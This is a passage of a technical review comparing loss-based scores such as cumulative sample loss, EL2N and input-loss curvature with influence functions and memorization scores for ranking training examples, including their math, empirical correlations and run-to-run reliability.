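| 0.1 | 0.90σ² | 0.18σ² | 0.21σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.10σ² | 0.18σ² | 9.9σ² |

Loss is nine times as large for the ordinary example as for the unusual one, and the influence function gives the two the same score on average. The expected influence score, 2σ²h(1 − h), peaks at a leverage h of 0.5 and then falls. But the exact effect is 47 times as large for the unusual example. In the extreme case of high leverage, a house alone in its district, the loss and estimated influence are both zero, yet without that house the model has no basis for predicting prices in the district.

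These problems matter only if some leverages are high. When the average leverage is 0.01 and no example is far above it, the factor 1 − h hardly reduces the residuals, and whether the rankings agree again depends mainly on how widely leverage varies.

### Logistic regression

With two classes, let p be the probability that the model gives the correct label. The residual then has size 1 − p and the loss is −log p. The estimated self-influence is

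$$(1-p)^2\,v, \qquad v = x^{\top}(X^{\top}WX)^{-1}x$$

where W is a diagonal matrix with the value p(1 − p) for each training example. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, interpret v as a prediction variance. It measures how uncertain the model's raw output for this input remains after training, before the model converts that output into a probability. Leverage has a counterpart here too, p(1 − p)v, and the Newton step again divides the estimate by 1 minus the leverage. Logistic regression has no exact formula like the one for squared error, because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move.

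Both −log p and (1 − p)² rise as p falls, so loss and influence give the same order when v is equal for all examples. Raising the loss from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies (1 − p)² by 91, but raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies it by only 2.5, because the residual, 1 − p, can't exceed 1. Among well-fitted examples, influence grows roughly with the square of the loss, so the order depends mostly on differences in loss. Among badly fitted examples, the residuals are all close to 1, so the order depends mostly on v.

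For instance, a photograph with p = 0.1 and v = 2 has a loss of 2.3 and an estimated influence of 1.62, while one with p = 0.001 and v = 1 has a loss of 6.9 and an estimated influence of 1.00. The first photograph has the greater estimated influence despite having a third of the loss. A ranking by loss could therefore match influence well across the whole dataset and still have its top 500 in the wrong order.

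The ranking also depends on which change a team measures. Nickl and colleagues show that deleting an example shifts the model's raw output for it by approximately the residual times the prediction variance, here (1 − p)v. This shift is proportional to the residual, whereas the change in loss is proportional to the residual squared, so leverage has more effect on a ranking by shift. In linear regression, if the log of the loss and the log of leverage are independent and have equal variance, the log of the loss has a correlation of 0.45 with the log of the shift in prediction, compared with 0.71 with the log of influence on the loss.

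Deleting an example lowers its predicted probability by approximately p(1 − p)²v, which for a given v is largest at p = 1/3 and falls on both sides. An example that the model still gets badly wrong after training on it has a high loss, but its probability is already so low that deleting it can hardly lower it further. Loss therefore doesn't rank examples by their effect on probability, even when v is the same for all of them. This is relevant to the memorization score, which is also a difference in probabilities, although a first-order formula is unreliable for changes as large as the ones that count as memorization.

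Nickl and colleagues used K-FAC to approximate the Hessian and compared the estimated shifts in probability with the actual shifts after deletion, for three neural networks on three datasets. The estimates roughly preserved the order of the examples. Most examples had almost no effect on their own prediction, but a small fraction had a large effect, often because the image was ambiguous or possibly mislabelled.

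### Several classes and the last layer

With more than two classes, loss no longer determines the size of the residual. The residual is a vector with one entry per class, equal to the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the length of the vector also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes. The table gives examples for three photographs from a dataset with ten classes.

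| Probability of the correct class | Remaining probability | Loss | Squared length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | all on one wrong class | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | evenly over nine classes | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | all on one wrong class | 1.61 | 1.28 |

The two photographs with a correct-class probability of 0.1 have the same loss, but one has a squared residual 1.8 times as large as the other. The photograph with the lowest loss has a larger residual than one with a higher loss. Squared residuals for the same loss can differ by at most a factor of two, regardless of the number of classes, so this difference usually matters less than a large difference in leverage.

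The direction of the residual also matters. Dorseuil and colleagues show that the influence estimate is gᵀMg, where g is the residual vector and M is a matrix with one row and one column per class. M replaces v and describes how changing the output for one class affects the outputs for every class. Confusing a dog with a wolf may therefore give a different influence from confusing it with a lorry, even at the same loss and residual length. Squared-error regression with several outputs is simpler because the estimate is 2‖e‖²h and the loss is ‖e‖², so the loss still determines the size of the residual and omits only the leverage.

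The last layer of most image and text classifiers is a logistic regression of this kind, and its inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers stay fixed, the formulas apply with the features in place of x. High leverage then means that the example's features are unlike those of most other examples. An image with unusual pixels may not have high leverage, because the earlier layers may discard whatever is unusual about it.

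In a classifier, leverage can rise with loss, which helps the two rankings agree. The factor p(1 − p) in the leverage is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, so examples with very low loss tend to have low leverage. In the networks that Dorseuil and colleagues trained, the Spearman correlation between leverage and loss was 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 on a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. At 0.91, multiplying by leverage can change the order only slightly.

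### Target sensitivity in neural networks

Leverage is the response of a fitted prediction to its own target, and this definition doesn't require a linear model. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, use it to extend the split between residual and leverage to whole neural networks. They define the target sensitivity Jᵢⱼ as the rate at which prediction i changes when the target of training example j changes and the model adjusts to it. If rⱼ is the residual of example j, the influence of that example on prediction i is

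$$\mathcal{I}_{ij} = J_{ij}\,r_j$$

Here influence means the change in the prediction per unit of extra weight on example j. Deleting the example reverses the sign.

The proof compares giving example j slightly more weight with slightly moving its target. Both changes push the parameters along the gradient of the model's output on that example. The strength of the push is proportional to the residual when the weight changes, but doesn't depend on the residual when the target moves. The inverse Hessian converts both pushes into parameter changes in the same way, so the residual is the only difference between them.

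The identity also shows that the influence function approximates deleting an example by moving its target onto the model's current prediction. In linear regression, deletion is exactly equivalent to moving the target onto the leave-one-out prediction, which is further from the original target by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Example A's target is 0.2 from the current prediction and 2 from the leave-one-out prediction.

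For an example's effect on its own prediction, i = j and the target sensitivity takes the place of leverage. Converting the change in prediction into a change in loss multiplies by the residual a second time, because the slope of the loss is proportional to the residual. Self-influence is therefore the squared residual times the target sensitivity, up to a constant. With squared error, this is 2e²h again, now for any network that meets the conditions. The loss already contains the squared residual, so only the sensitivity is missing. For example j's effect on a different prediction, the residual of example j stays the same, but the sensitivity can be positive or negative, and the loss on example j does not determine it.

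The identity is exact for the influence function under these conditions:

- Training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole training objective is zero. It doesn't have to be the lowest minimum.
- The Hessian at that point has an inverse.
- The loss on each example is a smooth function of one model output and one target.
- The loss is squared error, logistic loss, Poisson loss or another of the same mathematical family, known as canonical-link losses.

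For classifiers with several classes, an example's influence is a sum over classes, each with its own residual and sensitivity, so a single loss value can't replace the residuals.

Outside the canonical family, a different multiplier replaces the residual, and the link with loss can disappear. The Huber loss, which many regression models use to limit the effect of outliers, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Its slope is constant in the linear part, so two examples there with errors of 2 and 20 and the same output gradient have parameter gradients of the same size. The example with the larger error ranks far higher by loss, although the two have the same influence. Geertsema and Geertsema note that the identity also fails in the linear part, because moving the target slightly does not change the fit, while deleting the example generally does.

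The same relation holds if any invertible approximation, including a damped one, replaces the exact Hessian in both the influence and the sensitivity. Errors in the approximation therefore affect the sensitivity but not the residual. If the approximation is the identity matrix, which TracIn in effect uses at each checkpoint, the sensitivity is the squared length of the output's gradient.

Geertsema and Geertsema tested the sensitivities on small networks with one hidden layer, using between 2,000 and 1 million training examples. They changed one target at a time, continued training from the existing parameters until the gradient was almost zero, and compared the shifts in other predictions with those forecast from the sensitivities. On three tabular datasets, target sensitivity explained at least 99% of the variation in the shifts. Influence scores had correlations between −0.08 and 0.03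 with the same shifts, because multiplying by residuals of both signs reversed the direction of some forecasts. Residual and sensitivity therefore provide separate information, and a ranking by sensitivity alone would be no better a substitute for influence than a ranking by loss alone.

These experiments met the conditions by design. The networks were small and had a penalty on the parameters, and the optimizer ran until the gradient had almost vanished. Large networks rarely come close to meeting the conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the training loss of a large network often has flat directions or curves downwards at the final parameters. Where the loss curves downwards, an example's sensitivity to its own target can be negative. Damping can prevent this, and the split into residual and sensitivity then describes the damped influence score. A large network's residuals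 may also be almost zero by the end of training, in which case the ranking by loss depends on very small differences.

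## When during training should loss be measured?

An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 1%, so every training example starts with a loss of about log 100, or 4.6. By the end of training, a large network's loss is close to zero on nearly every example. Loss is therefore a poor way to distinguish examples at the start or end of training, and most of the useful differences appear in the epochs between.

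### Why the final loss can mislead

Suppose a trained network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct label for each of two photographs. One shows a typical dog, and 98% of networks trained without that photograph still label it correctly. The other shows a dog in a costume, and only 20% of networks trained without that photograph label it correctly. Both photographs have a final loss of 0.01, but their memorization scores are 0.02 and 0.80 if every network trained with them labels them correctly.

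In the extreme case, a linear regression model has enough parameters to fit every target exactly. Every leverage is then 1 and every residual is zero, however large the leave-one-out residuals are, so the final losses contain no information about the effect of deleting any example.

*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) compared final losses with Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.17 on CIFAR-100 and 0.50 on ImageNet. The correlation is higher on ImageNet probably because networks fit that dataset less completely.

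Influence functions share part of this problem, because the gradient at the final weights contains the same small residual. A residual ten times smaller makes estimated self-influence a hundred times smaller if the other factors stay the same. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the low-loss penalty. Loss and influence functions can therefore agree at the final weights because both rank the dog in the costume too low.

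TracIn can avoid some of the penalty by using earlier checkpoints, but the timing still matters. In one experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd planted a set of handwritten zeros in the training data. The step-by-step version of TracIn gave much higher scores to zeros that came early in an epoch than to later ones, although their actual influence was similar. The version that uses checkpoints did much better. Losses logged during training have the same weakness within an epoch, though shuffling the data before each epoch should even out the differences over a long run.

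Hammoudeh and Lowd propose a remedy, also described in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), which is to rescale every gradient to length 1. This helps with cross-influence, which then depends only on the gradients' directions. It doesn't help with TracIn's self-influence, because the dot product of a unit vector with itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score.

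### Cumulative sample loss

Ravikumar and colleagues add up each example's loss over the whole of training:

$$\text{CSL}(z)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(w_t,z)$$

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t and T for the number of steps. In practice, recording each example's loss once per epoch is enough. If the typical dog has an average loss of 2 for 5 epochs and 0.01 for the next 195, its CSL is about 12. If the dog in the costume has an average loss of 3 for 100 epochs and 0.01 for the next 100, its CSL is 301.

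A plausible reason CSL tracks memorization is that training on other dogs also lowers the loss on the typical dog. It lowers the loss on the costume photograph much less, so that loss stays high until repeated steps on the photograph itself bring it down. Early in training, the loss on an example therefore resembles its held-out loss. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) applies similar reasoning to text. The method interrupts training once the median loss has fallen by about 95%, when the model can classify the easiest texts without memorizing them. It then looks for texts whose labels fit poorly with the model's internal representation of them.

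Adding up losses also smooths out the noise from examples that a network learns, forgets and learns again. An alternative is to record the step after which the network labels an example correctly for the rest of training. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked this learning time on 150 random CIFAR-100 images, and computed each image's memorization score by leaving out that image alone. These scores closely matched Feldman and Zhang's estimates, which closely matched the learning times. LT-IQR also uses logged losses, but measures their spread instead of their sum.

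### What the bounds prove

Ravikumar and colleagues also give a proof that connects memorization to CSL through learning time. They define learning time differently, as the number of steps until the average squared gradient of an example's loss with respect to its pixels falls below a threshold. The argument runs as follows:

1. The total fall in loss during training limits the average size of the gradients with respect to the weights.
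2. The gradient with respect to the pixels is at most a constant times the gradient with respect to the weights, so a similar limit applies to it.
3. If the threshold equals this limit, learning time is proportional to the fall in loss.
4. Part of that fall happens only because the example is in the training data, and this part corresponds to the memorization score.

The result is a chain of two inequalities:

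$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mem}]\le\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{learning time}]+\frac{\beta}{L},\qquad \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\text{learning time}]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{CSL}]-\xi}{L}$$

L is the largest possible loss, κ is a constant, β is the most that deleting one example can change any loss, and ξ is an offset. The upper limit on memorization depends on these four quantities and CSL.

The symbol 𝔼 includes an average over a group of examples, so the inequalities don't determine the order within a group. They also don't imply that an example with a high CSL has a high memorization score. A photograph that the network never learns has a very high CSL but a memorization score of zero, because the network gets it wrong with or without training on it.

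The constants weaken the result further. β must bound the effect of deleting an example on its own loss, and in the proof this effect is at least L times the memorization score. The term β/L is therefore at least as large as any memorization score, so the first inequality holds whatever the learning time. Ravikumar and colleagues can drop β by assuming that, on average, a network trained without an example has a lower loss on it than an untrained network. This assumption is reasonable for most data but can fail for wrong labels. A confident network may give a wrong label a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, while an untrained network with 100 classes has a loss of 4.6.

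The offset ξ causes a different problem. The proof defines it as the same sum of losses shifted by one step, so subtracting it from CSL cancels everything except the initial loss minus the final loss. For the usual log loss, the theorem sets L to 1, which makes the limit about 4.6 for a well-fitted group of CIFAR-100 images, but a memorization score can't exceed 1 anyway. To compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues use the smallest ξ for all of them, which can only raise the limit. The proof therefore gives little reason to trust a ranking by CSL, and the case for it depends on experiments.

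### Agreement with memorization scores

Ravikumar and colleagues compared five scores with the published memorization scores, and the table shows how closely each one agreed. Forgetting frequency is how often the network switches from a correct to an incorrect label for an example. Loss sensitivity and input-loss curvature measure how the loss responds to small changes in the pixels.

| Score | CIFAR-100, cosine | CIFAR-100, Pearson | ImageNet, cosine | ImageNet, Pearson |
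|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Input-loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| CSL | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

CSL comes first on both datasets and does much better than the final loss. But this comparison uses cosine similarity, which is a poor measure of rank agreement because it doesn't subtract the average from each set of scores. If memorization scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, giving every photograph the same positive score produces a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though identical scores can't rank the photographs.

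This matters most for the highest-ranked examples. Among the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, CSL has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with memorization scores but a Pearson correlation of only 0.40. Among the top 50,000 in ImageNet, the figures are 0.94 and 0.21. Correlations usually fall when scores span a narrow range, but someone choosing 500 images has to rank them within that range.

The result also depends on the network. A second comparison on CIFAR-100 gave cosine similarities of 0.61 for VGG16, 0.73 for MobileNetV2 and 0.70 for Inception. The main text attributes the 0.87 to an Inception network too, but the appendix attributes the main results to a ResNet-18.

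*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) tested a measure closely related to CSL, the probability of the correct label averaged over all epochs. This average had a Spearman correlation with memorization scores of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The correlations are negative because memorized examples have low average probabilities. Input-loss curvature had correlations of 0.69 and 0.70 on the same datasets. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) repeated the test with two vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights and found correlations between −0.79 and −0.90 for average probability.

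These figures are encouraging for CSL but don't apply to it exactly, because averaging loss can rank examples differently from averaging probability. If one photograph has a probability of 0.5 in every epoch and another has 0.01 in half of them and 0.99 in the rest, both average 0.5. Their average losses are 0.69 and 2.31, so CSL gives the second a much higher score.

A team with only the final model and no logged losses can instead use holdout retraining, which trains the model further on new data and measures how much its predictions on the old examples change. The method's Spearman correlations with memorization scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 in the two studies, so holdout retraining ranks examples less accurately than average probability does.

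### Wrong labels and duplicates

Ravikumar and colleagues also randomly changed between 1% and 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested whether each score ranked the mislabelled images first. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random mislabelled image ranks above a random correctly labelled one. CSL scored between 0.985 and 0.990 throughout.

One of the rival scores, 1 minus the predicted probability of the given label, ranks examples in exactly the same order as loss at any single point in training. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.99 for CSL. By the time this score was measured, the network had fitted many of the wrong labels, but they could still be identified from their losses in earlier epochs.

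An AUROC close to 1 doesn't guarantee that the 500 top-ranked images are mostly mislabelled. At 1% noise, CIFAR-10 has 500 mislabelled images and 49,500 correctly labelled ones. CSL's AUROC of 0.9845 means that, on average, about 770 correctly labelled images rank above each mislabelled one. A few mislabelled images with very low ranks could account for most of that average, so the top 500 could be nearly all mislabelled or include many correctly labelled images.

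In another test, Ravikumar and colleagues added 250 duplicates to each dataset, and CSL found them with an AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. A high loss can reveal duplicates only when their labels conflict, as when a CIFAR-100 image is labelled both "crab" and "spider". A copy with the same label makes both images easier to learn and lowers their losses. A network gives identical images the same probabilities, and two labels can't both have a probability above 0.5, so the average loss on a conflicting pair is at least log 2, or 0.69, even at the end of training. The final loss can therefore also find these conflicting duplicates.

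### Input-loss curvature and the cost of logging

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed curvature before CSL. They use second derivatives with respect to the pixels of one image, whereas the Hessian in influence functions uses the model's parameters. The method shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random and measures how much the gradient of the loss changes:

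$$\text{Curv}(x)\;\propto\;\text{average of }\;\big\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x+hv)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The vector v contains a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, h is a small number, and the average is over several random vectors and all epochs. A high value means that a small change in the image would greatly change how the loss responds to further changes, as happens when the network fits an unusual image separately from its neighbours.

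Garg and colleagues reported cosine similarities between curvature and memorization scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. The later comparison with CSL reported only 0.69 and 0.62 for curvature, so CSL's lead may be smaller than it appears in the table. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, Garg and colleagues' similarities fell to 0.73 and 0.66, partly because the highest-curvature images then included many duplicates with conflicting labels (36 of the top 60 on CIFAR-100), which Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores had missed.

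Image generators memorize more as training continues. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that validation loss alone could not detect this, but loss curvature on the training data tracked how often memorized images appeared in the output.

Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that CSL takes about 10,000 times less compute than memorization scores and 14 times less than curvature. The first figure assumes that memorization scores require 10,000 training runs and CSL requires one. The ratio would be 2,000 with Feldman and Zhang's 2,000 ImageNet models. The second figure assumes ten random vectors per image and falls to 3.6 with two.

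All these ratios count the training run as compute needed for CSL, but CSL only requires an extra run if the model is already trained and nobody kept the losses. Repeating a 200-epoch run takes as much compute as 600 forward passes per example, while measuring the final loss takes one. Measuring loss at saved checkpoints is a compromise that takes one forward pass per example per checkpoint.

Collecting the probabilities during training took Zhao and Triantafillou 17% as long as a training run on CIFAR-10 and 8% as long on CIFAR-100. Computing curvature took about twice as long as a training run on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on CIFAR-100.

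### Scores from the first epochs

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measured examples only a few epochs into training. Their aim was to find examples that matter for learning the rest of the data, so their argument concerns cross-influence. They put a limit on the one-step effect that TracIn adds up, η g*·gⱼ, where η is the learning rate and gⱼ and g* are the gradients on example j and on another example:

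$$|\eta\,g^{*}\!\cdot g_j|\;\le\;\eta\,\lVert g^{*}\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert$$

For a given g*, the limit on example j's effect depends only on the length of gⱼ. An example with a short gradient therefore can't have much effect on any other example in that step. A long gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because it may be perpendicular to g* or cancel against other gradients. The limit is also the same whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

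The GraNd score is the average length of an example's gradient over several training runs. EL2N replaces the gradient with the residual vector. This approximates GraNd if each output's gradient is similar across examples and the gradients for different classes are roughly perpendicular, which is much like assuming equal leverage. EL2N takes less compute. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) obtains it from logged predictions, while GraNd needs an extra forward and backward pass per example for each early epoch.

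Gradient lengths from a single run did not work early in training. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs with different initial weights, which they think removes the dependence on any particular set of weights and leaves the properties of the data. So variation between runs matters more for early scores. Averaging also reduces the compute saved by scoring early, because ten runs of 20 epochs take as much compute as one full run of 200. With the same compute, a team that trains once and logs every loss gets both CSL and a finished model.

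*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* originally reported that GraNd worked even before training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) found that GraNd at that stage did no better than random selection. A software bug loaded the latest checkpoint when the user asked for step 0, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Before training, a network gives all classes similar probabilities, so the residuals are almost equally long and GraNd mostly reflects the size of the input. Kirsch reproduced the results for EL2N at epoch 20, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

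Paul and colleagues used EL2N to remove the lowest-scoring 50% of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and 25% of CIFAR-100 with a loss of at most about 1%. Later comparisons show that accuracy depends heavily on the amount removed. The table gives test accuracy in percent from *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025). CCS uses the same EL2N scores but selects both easy and hard examples instead of keeping only the hardest.

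| Dataset and accuracy with all data | Share removed | Random | Highest EL2N kept | CCS with EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95.5 | 50% | 93.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 95.5 | 75% | 89.4 | 80.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 78.2 | 50% | 71.1 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 78.2 | 75% | 61.7 | 31.2 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet, 73.5 | 50% | 70.3 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet, 73.5 | 75% | 63.3 | 40.9 | 64.5 |

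Keeping the highest-scoring examples beats random selection only on CIFAR-10 at 50%. On CIFAR-100, *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) found that EL2N beat random selection by 76.3% to 71.1% when it removed 30% of the data, but did worse than random selection when it removed half. CCS does much better with the same scores, so the main problem is keeping only the hardest examples. Paul and colleagues suspected that this leaves out whole groups of ordinary images. They also found that, when keeping 40% of CIFAR-10, it was best to drop about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when some labels were wrong.

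These experiments measure how removing thousands of images together affects test accuracy, so they don't show whether EL2N ranks single examples by influence. Findings on memorization are hard to reconcile. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorization scores and GraNd, EL2N or forgetting scores on CIFAR-100, while Zhao and Triantafillou found a correlation of −0.91 between memorization and average probability. Early measurement might explain the lack of correlation for EL2N, but not for forgetting scores, which can cover the whole run. Ravikumar and colleagues, however, found a Pearson correlation of 0.59 between forgetting and memorization scores.

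### Cumulative input gradients

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) replaces the loss in CSL with its gradient with respect to the pixels. Cumulative sample gradient (CSG) adds up the squared length of this gradient over training. The backward pass can compute the gradient with little extra work. Because the gradient contains the residual, it shrinks as the network fits the example, as the loss does, so it also has to be measured in earlier epochs.

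Ravikumar and colleagues report that CSG is about 10 times faster than CSL and 140 times faster than curvature. It is faster than CSL because it stops early. The average input gradient rises, peaks and declines during training. It peaks at the same time as the overall size of the weights, which a team can monitor without validation data. SGAL is a shortened CSL that sums the losses up to the stopping point. A published summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* gives the following Pearson correlations with memorization scores.

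| Score | Share of training needed | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 100% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SGAL | 10–30% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| CSG | 10–30% | 0.72 | 0.52 |

CSG is therefore less accurate on this measure than both CSL and the shortened sum of losses, which takes the same amount of training as CSG. CSG is slightly better than CSL at finding wrong labels. With 30% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.990 for CSL and 0.847 for SGAL. Stopping early saves compute only for someone who trains a network just to score the data. In one test, the network's accuracy was 63% at the early stop and 75% at the end of training, so anyone who needs the finished model has to continue training and can log the remaining losses too.

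### When the background is easier to learn than the object

The choice of epochs also affects which features make an example look easy. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied bird photographs in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The network learns the backgrounds before the birds. In a simplified two-class model of training, they prove that early in training, the expected loss falls below its starting value of log 2 for birds on their usual background and rises above it for birds on the other background, no matter how easy the birds themselves are to recognize.

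An ordinary land bird photographed over water can therefore have a higher CSL or EL2N score than a rare land bird in a field. To separate the two kinds of difficulty, Fazla and Hashemi train one network that relies mainly on the background and a second that has to learn what the first missed. They then compute a CSL for each. Training on the 10% of photographs their method selected raised accuracy by 11.3% on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

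A score that depends mostly on the background is a defect for someone selecting training data, but it may be less of a defect in a substitute for self-influence. A network trained without the photograph of the land bird over water may well label it a water bird, and then the photograph's memorization score is high too. The rare bird in the field may have a low memorization score because the background alone is enough for the network to label it correctly.

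## How much do the rankings change from one training run to the next?

The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, so each training run on the same 50,000 photographs ranks them differently, both by loss and by influence. A low correlation between loss and influence may therefore mean that they measure different things, or only that at least one of them is noisy.

### The reliability ceiling

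Suppose that an example's score in one run is its average over all possible runs plus some noise from that run. The reliability R of the score is the share of its variance across examples that comes from the stable averages. It equals the correlation between the scores from two independent runs. If the noise in loss is independent of the noise in influence, it adds to the variance of each score but not to their covariance, so

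$$\text{observed correlation}=\text{correlation of the stable averages}\times\sqrt{R_{\text{loss}}\,R_{\text{influence}}}$$

The correlation between the stable averages can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, that limit is √0.48, or about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.55 then implies a correlation of about 0.79 between the stable averages. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and a rough guide for Spearman correlations.

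If a score from one run has reliability R, averaging it over k runs raises the reliability to kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). With five runs, a reliability of 0.6 becomes 0.88 and a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.95. For two scores with these reliabilities, the highest correlation we could observe between them rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

The ceiling doesn't apply when loss and influence come from the same model. If a network happens to fit a photograph badly in one run, that photograph's loss and gradient are both large, so the two scores share some of their noise. A team that wants to replace the influence scores of one finished model needs the scores to agree within that model, while a team that plans to remove photographs and retrain needs a ranking that also holds for the next model.

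### Loss and other difficulty scores

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-20 network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and scored the training images in every run. One score was the loss averaged over training, which ranks the images in the same order as cumulative sample loss. They compared it with nine other scores, most of which are not influence measures.

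| Score | What it measures | Relation to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, accuracy, area under margin | Outputs averaged over training | Not influence measures |
| Forgetting, consistently learned | How often the network forgets an image, and when it learns it for good | Not influence measures |
| EL2N at epoch 20 | Length of the residual vector | One ingredient of self-influence |
| GraNd at epoch 20 | Length of the gradient | Within a run, same order as TracIn self-influence from that checkpoint |
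| Variance of gradients | How much the gradient at the pixels varies over training | Not an influence measure |
| Ensemble agreement | Similarity of the outputs of different models | Not an influence measure |
| Holdout retraining | Change in predictions after further training on other data | Resembles a removal effect, but isn't leave-one-out |

An image's rank often differed between two averages of the same score, each taken over five runs. The median change in rank was 3–10% of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places), depending on the score, and the 95% interval reached 10–40%. When Kwok and colleagues used each average to split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of the images switched halves. With two random splits, 50% would switch.

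If the scores follow a normal distribution, these disagreements imply a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.99 between the two five-run averages, and a reliability of between about 0.46 and 0.94 for a single run. This conversion is rough because the noise was generally larger for hard images than for easy ones. Even highly correlated rankings can differ a lot in their top 500.

Different scores agreed well once Kwok and colleagues averaged them over the 40 runs. Mean loss had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with every other score, and the lowest correlations involved ensemble agreement. Averages predicted the scores from individual runs less well than they predicted other averages, as the ceiling implies. But a few closely related pairs, including loss with accuracy and GraNd with EL2N, agreed better within a single run than a comparison with averages would suggest, because the paired scores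 share noise.

Kwok and colleagues then found the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between images. This combination weighted all ten scores nearly equally and accounted for about 85% of the variation, which they interpret as a common notion of difficulty. Ranking images by it was about as noisy as ranking them by a typical single score, so combining scores does not remove the need for more runs.

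The 85% figure is weak evidence that loss can replace influence, because none of the ten scores uses an inverse Hessian or compares models trained with and without an example. Kwok and colleagues suggest replacing Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores with a proxy that takes less compute, but the memorization scores are not among the ten. They also warn that a proposed proxy should match its target more closely than unrelated scores already match each other. A correlation of 0.65 between loss and a new influence estimate would be unremarkable by that standard.

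Changing the architecture changes how images rank, and averaging over runs can't remove this effect. Kwok and colleagues trained wider and deeper ResNets, and narrower and shallower versions of VGG, another design, 20 times each. For many images, the average score changed by more than the noise between runs could explain. Switching between ResNet and VGG had a larger effect than making a ResNet deeper. With most scores, the eight images most sensitive to architecture were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error.

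Overall rankings can still be similar across architectures. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared loss, the epoch at which a network learns an image, and an estimate of how regular the image is, using VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Spearman correlations were high across scores and networks. After 180 epochs, however, ResNet-18's training loss no longer correlated with the other scores, so a loss measured that late can be a poor choice even when averaged over many runs.

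### Influence on other predictions

Cross-influence can be far less repeatable. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s. Between runs, they changed only the initial weights or only the order of the training data. For each of 200 test images, they compared the influence scores of all the training images between pairs of runs. The table gives the average Spearman correlation and the average overlap between the top 10% of each ranking, where random rankings would overlap by 10%.

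| Method | New weights: Spearman | New weights: overlap | New order: Spearman | New order: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, step by step | 0.69 | 55% | 0.43 | 19% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

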